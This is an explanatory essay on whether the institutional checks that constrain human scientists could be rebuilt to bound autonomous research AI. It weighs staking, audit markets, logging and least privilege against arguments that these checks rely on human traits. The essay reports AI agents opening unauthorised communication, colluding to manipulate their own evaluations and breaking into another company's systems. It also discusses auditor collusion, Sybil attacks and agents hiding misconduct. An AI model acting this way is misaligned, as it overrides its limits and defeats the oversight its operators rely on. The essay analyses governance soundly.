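# Institutional checks on human scientists, and whether they could bound research AI

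## How human scientists are checked, and why the question arises for AI

Scientists have more freedom at work than most employees. Those who run a laboratory largely choose their own questions, and they compete for grants, instruments, staff and credit. Some handle pathogens or toxins, and many have knowledge that would be dangerous if misused. Very few have endangered the societies that pay them. One proposed explanation is that institutions restrain them. Journals, funders, committees, employers and colleagues all have some power over what a scientist does. Each of these powers is a check, an arrangement that lets someone other than the researcher stop, delay, correct or punish research.

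If institutions have kept ambitious people within bounds, similar institutions might also bound research AI, meaning AI systems that form hypotheses, plan and run studies, and interpret the results with little human direction. Whether they could depends largely on how the checks work on people, and whether they rely on human features that software lacks.

### Private ambition and public knowledge

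Merton's *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942) gave the classic sociological account. It describes science as running on a few shared norms: scientists should judge claims by impersonal criteria, treat findings as common property, act for the common enterprise (disinterestedness) and maintain organised scepticism. Merton thought fraud was strikingly rare among scientists, though this was an impression and not a measured rate. He credited the public, testable character of scientific claims and the close policing of experts by other experts, rather than any unusual virtue in scientists. Hillmert's *Normative Structure of Social Science* (2021) also stresses that Merton meant disinterestedness as a feature of the institution, not a trait of the individual scientist.

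Economists later described the incentive behind the norms. Dasgupta and David (1985), in *Information Disclosure and the Economics of Science and Technology*, started from the rule of priority, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever announces it first. A scientist who keeps a finding secret gets no credit for it, and a rival may announce it first, so scientists who want credit have a reason to disclose. People who develop technology want the income from an invention, and they often earn more by patenting it or keeping it secret. Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) classed science as a way of allocating resources outside the market, in which knowledge is a public good and priority is the incentive to disclose it. Fast disclosure also helps to weed out mistakes because, as David explains in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, other researchers can quickly discard an unreliable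 finding once it is public, or confirm it and combine it with what they already know.

In *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell describes publication pressure, peer review and competitive funding as highly imperfect means of reconciling scientists' private ambitions with public knowledge, and he worries that AI tools are widening the gap. His evidence is a study by Hao and colleagues of more than 40 million papers. According to Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, the study found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and drew nearly five times as many citations, while the range of topics under study shrank by 4.63% and engagement between scientists fell by 22%. These associations do not prove that AI caused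 the narrowing, but it occurred among human scientists who worked under all the usual checks.

Merton's norms and the priority rule help explain why scientists publish and why much of what they publish is sound. They don't explain why it has mostly been safe, since the priority rule rewards the first person to announce a new toxin as much as the first to announce a vaccine. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's explanation for this safety before arguing for a more institutional view. Bostrom compares technological progress to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful but survivable). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck.

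Sundaram replies that scientists work in communities whose own training, norms and rules steer research well before any law does. In a much-cited case from the early 1970s, after biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues publicly asked their field to put off some of the experiments until a conference could meet. As far as anyone can tell, the field complied, although the experiments had harmed no one. The conference, held at Asilomar in California in 1975, matched levels of laboratory containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment, and its recommendations became the basis of much American regulation.

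Asilomar is good evidence that a scientific community can pause its own work before harm occurs, but weaker evidence against Bostrom. The participants thought direct harm unlikely, and pausing work that was probably harmless does not show what the same community would do if the danger were real and the potential reward enormous. Institutions and luck may both have contributed to the safe record, and nobody has a clean way to separate their effects. To the extent that the record was luck, copying the institutions faithfully for research AI would not reproduce it.

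### Five families of checks

The checks on a working scientist fall into five families, which differ in who decides, at what stage, and what the scientist can lose.

In peer review, other researchers in the field assess a manuscript, and an editor decides, on their advice, whether to publish it. After a bad review, the author may lose the publication and perhaps the credit for being first, but the review cannot undo the experiment, which is already finished.

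Funders decide earlier, when a public agency, charity or company chooses which proposals to pay for, usually after asking other scientists to rank them. They decide again when a grant comes up for renewal. The funder's agreement names a principal investigator, the scientist who answers to the funder and the university for the project. If the funder refuses a proposal or renewal, that scientist can lose staff, equipment and eventually the laboratory.

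Work overseen by an ethics or biosafety committee may not begin until the committee approves it. In the United States, an institutional review board (usually called a research ethics committee elsewhere) must approve research on human subjects, and an institutional biosafety committee reviews work with recombinant DNA and hazardous biological agents. A scientist who goes ahead without approval risks losing the project, access to the laboratory and sometimes the job.

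Reputation checks scientists more slowly, and mostly after the fact. Colleagues and employers decide over many years whom to cite, hire, promote and work with, and a scientist they catch fabricating data can lose their support all at once. The main reward in this system is tenure, a permanent academic post from which a university can dismiss the holder only for serious cause, but tenure also weakens the employer's control over the scientists who earn it.

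The limited length of a career hardly fits the definition of a check, because nobody makes a decision. Retirement, illness and death end each scientist's control over a laboratory, a budget and other people's appointments, regardless of how good the work has been. The scientist's accumulated influence lapses, and younger researchers with other ideas get their turn.

### Truth, harm and power

Oversight of science has at least three aims: keeping results true, preventing harm from the work, and limiting the power of any one researcher. A check that serves one aim well may do nothing for the others.

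Peer review and replication mainly help establish what is true. The natural world does too, in a sense, because it doesn't try to deceive the experimenter, as King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*. A scientist with a false theory will tend to run into contrary results eventually, but nothing comparable happens to a scientist whose theory is correct and dangerous. The standard example is dual-use research, whose results could be used for both good and harm. An accurate, well-reviewed paper on how a virus spreads can be useful to a terrorist, and greater accuracy makes it more useful.

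Ethics and biosafety committees are mainly responsible for preventing harm, but their aim too can be narrower than it looks. The organisers at Asilomar left biological warfare and gene therapy off the agenda. According to the historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, they treated the matter as a technical problem with a technical solution and excluded larger questions about the purposes of the research and its possible abuse. Containment rules of that kind protect against accidents, but offer much less protection against someone who intends harm.

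The limits on scientists' power get the least attention, perhaps because no committee is responsible for them. They are side effects of competition for grants, colleagues' freedom to leave, and retirement. Individual scientists can already have considerable power. Sundaram describes how a doctoral student in the natural sciences depends on the principal investigator for money, materials, equipment and intellectual direction, so a student with ethical worries may have little room to act on them. Early success also tends to bring more success, regardless of merit. Research AI could change the scale of this power. King lists what advanced AI-assisted science requires, including computing power, proprietary data, the most capable models, and automated laboratories, in which software instructs robots to carry out experiments. A few companies, states and rich universities hold most of these, and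 he warns that they could form "a new scientific aristocracy". Such a group might hold its power without publishing anything false or breaking any safety rule.

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, makes a similar distinction between what a population of AI agents can achieve, including reliable knowledge, and whether its activity stays within purposes set by humans. He wants researchers to measure the two separately, because an institution could raise scientific output while weakening accountability. This warning also applies to evidence about AI and peer review. If an AI reviewer catches more errors than a human one, that helps make findings more reliable, but it doesn't resolve the questions of harm and power.

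### What the checks may depend on

A check on people may work only because they are slow, have to be physically present, or need one another. An AI system could lack any of these traits, and the way the check failed would depend on which one was missing.

A check that has to keep up with researchers depends on how fast they work relative to the reviewers. The effort of writing a grant proposal, for example, limits how many proposals a funder receives. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, saw that limit disappear in Research City, an artificial scientific community in which AI agents compete for computing time. One small call for proposals drew close to a hundred. Journals face a similar mismatch, and *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026) concludes that preserving human review will require a cap on the number of papers each author may submit.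 Faster reviewers might restore the balance, provided they review well.

Physical presence matters most in laboratory work. A biologist who grows a pathogen works in the same room and can catch it, which is a strong reason to be careful even without institutional rules. Other people are in the room as well. Sundaram found that even community laboratories for amateur biologists screen their members and may require them to work in pairs or groups, partly so that they talk about what they are doing. In a cloud laboratory, the customer specifies an experiment through software, and robots and technicians carry it out at a distant site. Human customers already work this way, and research AI normally would too, except that an AI system has no body that a pathogen could infect.

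Reputation restrains most scientists because they need colleagues, income and standing, and fear losing them if they are disgraced. King observes that an AI system cannot currently lose a job, a professional licence or its liberty, and does not suffer the ordinary reputational consequences of misconduct. Törnberg adds that operators can copy an agent, replace it or run it under a new identity, so a bad record need not follow it. It is also unclear how scientific rewards would apply to AI. The priority rule assumes a claimant who wants the credit, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) notes that a machine discovery may come from a pipeline of many agents at several institutions.

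Some checks in the five families do not depend on these features. A funder can refuse computing time to a machine as easily as to a professor. King recommends safety interlocks on laboratory equipment that the AI planner physically cannot override, and these stop a robot arm regardless of who wrote the command. Most real checks depend partly on these features. A biosafety committee, for instance, has a formal veto that does not depend on the applicant's feelings, but in practice it also relies on applicants to describe their work honestly, which they do partly because they have careers to protect.

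### Research AI in late 2026

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery (2026)* divides scientific autonomy into four questions: who chooses the objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries it out and recovers from faults, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Machines now do much of the work covered by the middle two. Agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, search the literature, propose hypotheses, write and run code and draft papers, and some operate laboratory robots. People mostly still set the goals. King's survey, from August 2026, found no system that could match a first-rate human scientist in range, depth or independence; most of today's systems work in domains that humans chose, and they rarely decide for themselves which problems are important. Bisht and colleagues note that in some prominent successes, including a drug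 candidate for an eye disease and millions of candidate crystal structures, human researchers had specified the problem, supplied the data and defined success. (They exempt mathematics, where software can check a proof within seconds.) Judging the evidence is the weak point. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 working systems, mostly in computing research, and classed nine as closed loops, in which results feed back into the next round of work. Only one of the nine had outside validation inside the loop, and it predates language-model agents. Even so, human direction can be minimal. The stated aim of *ScientistTwo* (2026), a system from Google Cloud AI Research and the University of Waterloo, is for a person to specify a challenge and the AI to do the rest. In Research City, which has about ten thousand AI researchers, the human in charge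 asked only for better pretraining, the main phase of training a language model. The agents chose the approach, and one group reported reaching the same quality with about 30% less computing. Other groups in the city dispute that result, and no outside reviewer has yet examined it.

As long as a person sets the goal, institutions can hold the operator to account, meaning the person or organisation that runs the research AI and answers for it. Törnberg and King both want responsibility to stay with humans and their organisations. King adds that blaming whoever took the last step is too simple, because model developers, laboratory owners, funders and others each control part of what happens, and that a person who signs off at the end provides only the appearance of accountability unless they have the knowledge, time and authority to intervene. Research City shows how much can happen between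 the operator's decision and the result. After a human opens a call for proposals, nobody needs to do anything until the reports come in. Over several calls, the agents filed about 150 proposals, and a panel of AI judges chose a few tens of them to fund. A check on the operator covers the wording of the call and the size of the budget, but not the choices made between the call and the reports.

Those choices can go badly wrong. In July 2026, as Törnberg recounts, about 1,200 AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations found an unauthorised way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant them to work in isolation. They divided up tasks, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and organised efforts to manipulate their own evaluations. About 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking security tests, not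 doing science, so the episode is only indirect evidence about research AI. But OpenAI was operating the agents and had set their tasks, and it had not asked them to break in.

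## The case that the checks can be rebuilt for research AI

Some researchers think the checks on human scientists can be rebuilt for AI because a check is, in their view, a set of rules about information, permission and resources. For example, ethics committees and funders both receive information about planned research, and they control the permission or money the researcher needs. Existing institutions rely on scientists being slow and caring about their reputations, but the rules could be rewritten for AI systems that are fast and have no reputation to protect.

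Finance offers a precedent for checks that work at machine speed, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). Automated high-frequency trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, and new curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt a market automatically once prices move too far. People set the threshold in advance, so nobody has to react in time. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that science has renegotiated its institutions before, after recombinant DNA, IVF and gene editing. They trace peer review to a journal founded in 1665.

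### Science as an economy

The most detailed proposal is *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, which Nenad Tomašev and six colleagues at Google DeepMind published in September 2026 as their personal views. They describe science as already being an economy, in which peer review and tenure are ways of deciding who gets scarce resources such as funding and laboratory access. If the purpose of these institutions is to allocate resources, other mechanisms could do the same for machines. The authors doubt that the human institutions will be adequate, because they run at a human pace and depend on social trust and informal talk.

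The scheme could restrain research AI because testing ideas remains expensive even as the cost of producing them falls towards zero. Software can predict millions of crystal structures, but chemists or robots still have to make the promising ones. Bringing a new drug to market costs about $2.6 billion, by one estimate that Tomašev and colleagues cite, and trials for chronic diseases have to follow patients for years. An AI system that can generate ten thousand experiments still needs a laboratory to run them, and whoever controls the laboratory can set conditions. This leverage is weaker in mathematics and computing research, where checking a result takes little more than computing power.

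One condition would be a persistent identity, a verifiable label that links an agent's past conduct to its present requests. A laboratory could then turn away an agent with a record of false claims. Another would be a stake, meaning money or access that a participant deposits in advance and forfeits for misconduct. The paper's example concerns negative results, which human scientists seldom publish. An institution could earn licensing fees by registering its failed experiments, so that others needn't repeat them. But fees would also reward anyone who mass-produced pointless experiments or faked a failure to mislead a rival. The institution would therefore deposit a stake in proportion to the fee it asked, and lose it if auditors later found that the data was faked or mass-produced.

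Forecasting markets would take over part of the job of grant panels. Before anyone ran an experiment, AI critics would bet computing credits on whether the idea was sound and feasible, and the resulting price would help decide whether it was tested in a laboratory. There is some evidence that such markets can work. People trading in prediction markets have correctly forecast which published experiments would replicate, and Tomašev and colleagues cite work suggesting that groups of AI agents with different outlooks can do so too.

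Markets of this kind favour ideas that pay off soon, so the authors expect them to neglect areas such as pure mathematics and the diseases of poor countries. Public grants and tenure partly solve this problem for human scientists by shielding them from market pressure. Under the authors' proposal for research AI, governments would build public computing reserves dedicated to foundational research, and a small levy on commercial discoveries would pay for basic science. Software would allocate computing time at machine speed and call in people when a request was large or its merits were uncertain.

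All of this needs records that nobody can change unnoticed. Before evaluation, software would compute a hash (a short string that changes if anyone alters the file) of each idea and experimental plan and store it on a shared ledger. Later entries would show which earlier results an agent had used. Payments would run through smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement once its conditions are met.

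### From a claim to a payment

Suppose a university's research AI announces a new catalyst for an industrial reaction. The university has already deposited its stake, and the ledger holds hashes of the plan and the data. A chemical company buys a licence. Under Tomašev and colleagues' scheme, a smart contract would pay the university part of the fee and lock the rest in escrow, where neither the university nor its AI could access it.

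The market would then offer a bounty for an independent replication. A cryptographic lottery, which no participant can steer, picks each auditor. The auditor, an AI agent, designs a test without knowing who made the claim or what other auditors are finding, and an independent laboratory runs it. Each auditor files a sealed verdict and opens it only after the others have filed theirs, so none can copy another's answer. The market would presumably have to pay the laboratory the same amount whatever it found, since a bounty that depended on a successful replication would work as a bribe.

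If the catalyst works, the contract releases the rest of the fee. If it doesn't, the money stays locked, the shared record changes to show the failure, and groups that have built on the result automatically receive a notice. Such notification works badly in human science, where discredited papers can still be cited for years.

The university would forfeit its stake only if there were evidence of cheating, not merely because the replication failed. An impure chemical or a drifting instrument can spoil an honest experiment, and a rule that punished every failure would push research AI towards safe, minor claims. If monitoring showed that the university's agent and an auditor had agreed to pass a false result and split the payout, both agents would lose reputation and permissions, and the market would seize the stake. The financial loss would fall on an organisation run by people, whether or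 not it also deterred the AI system.

Human scientists are mostly unpaid for replication, which takes time from their own projects, so paying for it would be a real improvement. But the escrow covers only claims that earn money, and a reliable recipe for a toxin would pass the replication. Under the proposal, separate safeguards would address that danger, such as screening what agents order from laboratories.

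### Where the design could fail

Tomašev and colleagues expect people and agents to try to cheat, and collusion is the most direct way. If 5 of 100 registered auditors would pass a false result for a share of the payout, a claimant who could choose an auditor would choose one of those five. A lottery would pick one of them only 5% of the time, and if the market drew two auditors for each claim, both would be corrupt for about one claim in 500.

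These odds hold only if nobody can add auditors at will. If a dishonest operator registered 100 copies of one agent as separate auditors, 105 of the 200 would be corrupt, and a single draw would pick one of them more than half the time. Security researchers call the use of many false identities a Sybil attack, and it could also inflate the price of an idea in the forecasting market. Persistent identity is meant to prevent this, but the paper calls it an open research question for AI, because agents are easy to copy and can create sub-agents or modify the software around them. For now, it would be easier to verify the institution behind each agent, since universities and companies are much harder to duplicate.

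Payment also requires proof that a physical experiment took place. A smart contract has no direct access to a laboratory, so if it pays on the basis of a written report, someone can collect the money with a false one. The proposed remedy is a secure chip in each instrument that signs every measurement along with the time and the machine's settings. Software could then confirm that the data came from a certified instrument, but not that the sample matched its label or that nobody had fed the sensor a false signal. The proposal therefore also includes additional monitoring and a record of where the compounds came from.

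Stakes also favour the rich, because a deposit that a large company hardly notices could keep a small university out. The authors concede that this is hard to avoid fully. They present a design but no trial of the whole scheme, though parts of it exist, including human prediction markets and online collectives that fund early biomedical research by selling shares in its intellectual property.

### Reformed institutions

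Jimenez and colleagues, most of them physicists and astronomers, want AI scientists, but only within reformed institutions. Some of them built Denario, a system of cooperating agents. In one demonstration, it independently found the hidden symmetries that keep certain theories of gravity consistent. They reject the idea that rules mainly slow a technology down, pointing out that traffic codes and driving licences made cars usable on a large scale. They identify six governance problems, and the table pairs each with the proposal of theirs that fits it best.

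| Problem | What could go wrong | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use risk | Agents with chemical, biological, laboratory or hacking tools make harmful work easier | Evaluate agents before deployment, restrict dangerous capabilities and keep audit logs |
| Autonomous experimentation | Agents start physical experiments that nobody authorised | Require explicit, logged human authorisation |
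| Publication flooding | Plausible but false papers outrun reviewers, and later AI models train on them | Attach a machine-readable history and rerunnable code to each paper, and automate routine checks |
| Homogenisation | Groups that query the same models converge on the same methods | Fund unorthodox methods and replications that try to break a result |
| Knowledge collapse | People stop acquiring the expertise that deeper advances need | Promote scientists for depth and insight, not volume of papers |
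| Unsafe self-improvement | AI-generated results feed into new AI systems in a loop | Monitor the sources of training data, and require human authorisation before anyone releases a self-modifying agent |

Homogenisation and knowledge collapse could happen even if every agent obeyed every rule. No stake or permission system would catch them, because they result from the combined choices of thousands of laboratories. Funders and universities would have to act, but few funders track whether the methods they pay for are becoming more alike.

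Jimenez and colleagues also acknowledge that existing rules fall short. Many journals ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but disclosure is voluntary and impossible to enforce. Instructions in ordinary language are inadequate as a safeguard, because agents have already acted outside their intended limits. They want cloud laboratories and institutional review boards to adopt logged human authorisation as a baseline, but admit that nobody has settled how to make authorisation effective in a working laboratory. A scientist who sees fluent, convincing requests all day may stop thinking critically about them.

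### Research without an independent researcher

These proposals assume that something like an artificial scientist will exist and ask how to govern it. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks that even very capable AI need not take that form. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* he treats intelligence as a resource that people can organise the way they already run large projects. Nobody who works on a spacecraft, for example, understands all of it. Teams propose plans, managers choose among them, units carry out defined tasks within fixed budgets, and monitors report problems.

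AI research could run the same way. Several models would compete to propose studies, and others would look for flaws in the proposals. People would choose among the proposals, with AI advice. Specialised systems would then carry out the parts, each with a limited task, budget and authority, and the results would be used to revise the plan. Drexler argues that a system whose whole job is to finish one analysis on time and within budget has no reason to gather resources or resist being shut down, though he accepts that a system with an open-ended goal might well do both. Developers, he argues, can build systems with such limited jobs. He expects AI in these roles to be "more stable, transparent, bounded, and steerable" than people, who have personal agendas and ambitions. If he is right, an AI system's lack of a career removes a common motive for misconduct as well as a means of punishing it.

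The parts of such a system might still conspire. Drexler proposes giving them opposing roles, training them differently and limiting their communication, so that the system can be trusted even if some of its parts can't. Limits on communication are hard to enforce, as OpenAI learned from its agents in July 2026. That episode doesn't show whether opposing roles and varied training would have stopped the agents. It is also unclear how much research divides neatly into bounded tasks, since scientists often discover what the task is only after they have started.

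Narayanan and Kapoor arrive at a similar position by treating AI as an ordinary technology. They think discussions of control focus too much on the extremes of training a model to behave well and having a person approve everything it does. Requiring approval for everything usually leads people to approve without checking, or else a less careful competitor wins. Engineering and computer security offer many options in between. Auditors can assess a system before and during its use, and monitoring can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Fail-safes return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access its task requires.

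Organisational controls add to these. Narayanan and Kapoor describe existing institutional controls on important decisions, from financial controls to safety regulation, as several layers of protection against an AI system that acts against its users' intentions. They also expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so that a system that misreads instructions fails early, when it can do little harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they still favour less drastic ways of making society resilient over extraordinary government powers, though they acknowledge that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

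Their optimism about control depends on a forecast that AI will not become much more capable than people who use AI. A reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, rejects the claim that control is sufficient without alignment (AI systems aiming at what their developers intend). If the reply is right, layers of organisational control might work well on today's research AI but fail on its successors.

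### Why a machine may be easier to inspect

A laboratory notebook contains what the scientist chose to write down. The operator of a research AI can keep much more, including every command, intermediate file and abandoned analysis. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), Luo and colleagues measured how much these extra records help a checker. They had a language model look for faults in research by AI systems, using either the finished paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. One fault was data leakage, in which a system gains improper access to the data meant for testing it. With only the paper, the checker was right 45.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the logs and code as well, it was right 80% of the time. For selective reporting, in which a system tries many analyses and reports only the best, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%. Even with the logs and code,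 the checker wrongly flagged 22% to 29% of sound cases, depending on the fault.

The same kind of record is possible in a physical laboratory. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a single scientist gave high-level guidance while AI agents repeatedly took measurements, analyzed them and decided what to do next. Complete logs of the communication among the agents and the scientist show who was responsible for which decision. Human research teams rarely leave a comparable record.

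A complete record can still be too laborious to use. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes that a research agent counts as auditable only if verifying its claims takes far less effort than producing them (E_verify ≪ E_generate). Reviewers must be able to check the claims using the output, the cited sources and a structured record that connects them, without rerunning experiments or reconstructing the reasoning from raw logs. Current systems fail this test. Evaluators of one, the AI Scientist, spent hours tracing code and logs to learn what it had actually optimised, which took nearly as much effort as doing the research themselves.

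Better-organised records seem to help auditors check AI research. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) compares a system called XCIENTIST with others on three computational studies, counting claims that had drifted from the evidence or that an auditor could not verify. These made up between 3.6% and 16.7% of XCIENTIST's claims, a lower share than its rivals had in all nine comparisons, mainly because fewer of its claims were unverifiable. Its claims were therefore easier to check, but not necessarily more accurate. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors examined 50 claims from each of three systems and did best with DiscoveryAgent's records. One of the other systems supplied an unstructured directory of logs, code and data. Even capable auditors missed errors when the relevant evidence was hard to find. In both studies the developers compared their own system with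 others, so independent audits would be more convincing.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that detailed logs may be unreadable to human experts. Other AI systems would then have to do much of the reading, and they may not be independent of the systems they check.

Repeated testing is a clearer advantage. A trained model stays the same until somebody retrains it, so an examiner can give a thousand copies the same opportunity to fake a result, count how many take it, and repeat the test with one detail changed, which no university can do with a job candidate. If an agent keeps notes between tasks, the examiner would also have to reset its memory. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can examine a system's internal workings, although how much they learn depends on the system's design and on progress in interpreting such models. However, a system may behave well only while someone is testing it.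 Researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as an important but ordinary engineering problem.

Operators can also narrow an AI system's permissions much further than an employer can narrow a scientist's. Tomašev and colleagues illustrate this with sensitive data such as hospital records. An outside research AI would never see the records, but would send a specific request to the hospital. The hospital's own certified agent would run the analysis inside a secure computing environment with the minimum access needed, then shut down once the request was met. The hospital would review the result and remove anything that could identify patients before sending it out. A human analyst who did the same job would remember what was in the files. The narrow permissions do limit the research, because the hospital would accept only concrete requests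 and the outside AI could not browse the records for unexpected patterns.

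## The case that the checks bind only human researchers

Two arguments cast doubt on the idea that the rules that check human scientists would work as well on AI. The first is that these rules work because of what humans are like, so the same rules would not restrain AI. The second is that institutions do much less to prevent harm than the idea assumes, and that scientists are mostly harmless because they want what other people want and can do little alone.

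### What a check needs from the person checked

A human scientist has one body and one career, and nobody can copy her. She needs a salary and colleagues, fears public disgrace or prison, and is about as able as the people who review her work. All of this gives her reason to obey an ethics committee that turns her down, and without it the committee's rules would constrain her much less.

In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) argues that scientists accept explanations from human colleagues, whose brains are no easier to read than a neural network, for social reasons. A researcher who gives unreliable explanations loses credibility, colleagues can exclude one who cheats, and anyone can ask follow-up questions. AI agents have "no careers, reputations, or incentives", and their answers may not reflect how they reached a result. Science has replaced personal acquaintance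 with formal procedures before. *Nature* made outside refereeing compulsory only in 1973, and when papers began to list thousands of authors, physicists developed statements of each author's contribution. But those procedures still left a person whom others could question and punish.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) also discusses punishment. An agent does not by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or a prison term would deter it. Developers could try to give agents these interests, but an agent that valued its own money could come into conflict with the people it works for, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being shut down.

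Rules on research misconduct distinguish fraud from honest error by what the researcher knew and intended. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) point out in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* that AI has no moral agency, so people could label every false result it produces an honest error.

### Employees who refuse

The same argument applies to the organisations that employ scientists. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher (2025) argues that much of what keeps companies and governments lawful is unwritten. Employees refuse unlawful orders, resign or tell the press, and leaders who expect this often don't give such orders. One of his examples is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose refusal to treat a missile warning as real in 1983 may have prevented a nuclear war. An institution that ran entirely on AI might have nobody who would refuse.

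Fisher points out that other people carry out a committee's decisions, and any of them can go over a superior's head to report that someone is ignoring those decisions. The same applies to a biosafety committee. Its members aren't in the laboratory all day, so they may learn of an unapproved experiment only because a technician objects. If an AI system replaces the technician and obeys its user completely, the committee may never hear of the experiment.

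OpenAI's agents caused trouble in July 2026 by doing things nobody had asked them to do. More obedient agents would have been safer in that case, but a perfectly obedient agent would carry out an unlawful experiment if its operator asked for one. Developers who try to stop agents from acting without instructions could therefore make them more likely to help with unlawful experiments.

Fisher argues from examples and doesn't measure how often employees refuse, or how often leaders hold back for fear that they will. He also acknowledges that soldiers commit many abuses despite their consciences. Refusal is probably a real check, but his evidence doesn't show that it is reliable.

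### When checks fail together

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, develops the part of the argument that concerns ability. He observes that theories of government assume roughly comparable minds in those who govern and those they govern. He sets out six criteria for a governing institution, including whether overseers can hold it to account, whether citizens can contest its decisions, and whether anyone can correct it or shut it down. He applies them first to existing institutions and then to an imagined superintelligent authority that has a limited mandate and tries to fulfil it.

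Checks can work despite a moderate gap in expertise, as they do for central banks. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than the legislators who oversee them. But legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders with help from staff economists, and replace those leaders when their terms end. Even if a bank is secretive about its reasoning, its leaders still have to answer questions, so a weakness in one check doesn't disable the others.

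Rost argues that a far more capable AI would weaken all of these checks at once, because each depends on overseers who can judge the AI's performance for themselves. They might see a good outcome but be unable to tell whether the AI caused it. They might not understand its testimony, and they could not be sure that a penalty would work on a system able to evade it.

Suppose a funder, a biosafety committee and a journal each miss one dangerous project in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss one dangerous project in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if they all miss the same projects, because none of their experts can follow the work, the rate stays at one in ten, and adding a fourth reviewer of the same kind would not help.

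Rost writes about AI that governs rather than AI that does research, but he expects the same pattern wherever the gap in ability grows faster than tools for interpreting AI can close it. Part of his result, that the usual checks fail once the gap is radical, follows from his definitions, because he calls a gap radical once it is wide enough to degrade those checks. His more useful finding is that several checks that look separate depend on the same thing. Today's research AI, which King judged to be behind first-rate human scientists, has probably not yet reached a radical gap.

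Some checks, such as a cap on computing time or a locked freezer, work even if nobody understands the research, provided nobody can be talked into lifting them. Rost himself suggests lessening the problem by having several AI systems check one another and by confining a superintelligent system to areas where people can judge the results.

### Who is left to punish

The people who run an AI system have something to lose even if the system does not. Resnik and colleagues imagine an AI study of how much weight a roof can bear that fails to allow for heavy snow. The roof collapses and kills 50 people. It makes no sense to hold the AI responsible, but a court could still look at the people who oversaw its work, the developers who designed it and the company that sold it. Resnik and colleagues think the problem is manageable if institutions define each person's duties clearly. For now, the legal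 framework is unclear enough that they think researchers may try to blame the system for their own decisions.

A penalty might also work on an agent that feels no fear. *How to Count AIs* (2026) defines an agent as something that acts in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, whether or not it feels anything when it fails. If an agent needs computing time to reach its goal, a rule that punishes misconduct by taking computing time away could change what it does. But hiding the misconduct would serve the goal equally well, so the penalty would work only as well as the means of detection. *Institutional AI* (2026), which argues for rebuilding the checks, accepts this kind of reasoning and relies on external, enforced rules.

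Mo and Fisher accept that AI lacks the human traits behind existing checks, but neither concludes that substitutes are impossible. Mo wants software to record everything research agents do, as a technical substitute for reputation. People would inspect random samples and anything the software flagged, and review high-stakes claims in full. Fisher wants legislatures and courts to use AI in their oversight while people stay in charge. The stronger claim, that no substitute could work, needs further support, and the best so far is Rost's point about ability.

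### Shared motives and limited power

The other argument starts from the fact that most scientists do not want to hurt anyone. Those who do would need money, materials and help, and most of the people they asked would be horrified. If that is the main reason science has been safe, even a perfect copy of its institutions for research AI would lack the most important safeguard, which is people's unwillingness to cause harm. Parts of this argument appear in several works, usually in support of a different conclusion.

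*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the claim that AI systems with many different goals would seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal. Money is useful in much the same way, but the paper attributes a person's restraint in pursuing it to their also valuing other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Resnik and colleagues argue similarly that personal, social, political and economic values drive most human research. They say nobody has any assurance that research begun by AI would support human values.

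A warning from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, relies on the claim that individuals can do little alone. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalls how the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people by releasing sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to Gizmodo, he fears that AI will raise a "disturbed loner", who wants to kill but lacks the discipline or skill, to the capability of a virologist with a PhD. He is concerned here with people who misuse AI, but he assumes that a lack of skill has helped protect the public.

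Large projects face a different obstacle because they need many willing people. Fisher notes that leaders have to act through layers of managers, and that a conspiracy becomes harder to maintain as it grows. If each of 100 participants independently had a 1% chance of exposing a plot, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. With 500 participants it is over 99%. Adding copies of an AI model might not raise the chance of exposure in this way, because if one copy is disposed to keep quiet, the others probably are too. Copies can still behave differently, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents took no part in the July 2026 break-in. But an operator who can run a thousand agents has much of the labour of a large organisation without having to persuade a thousand people.

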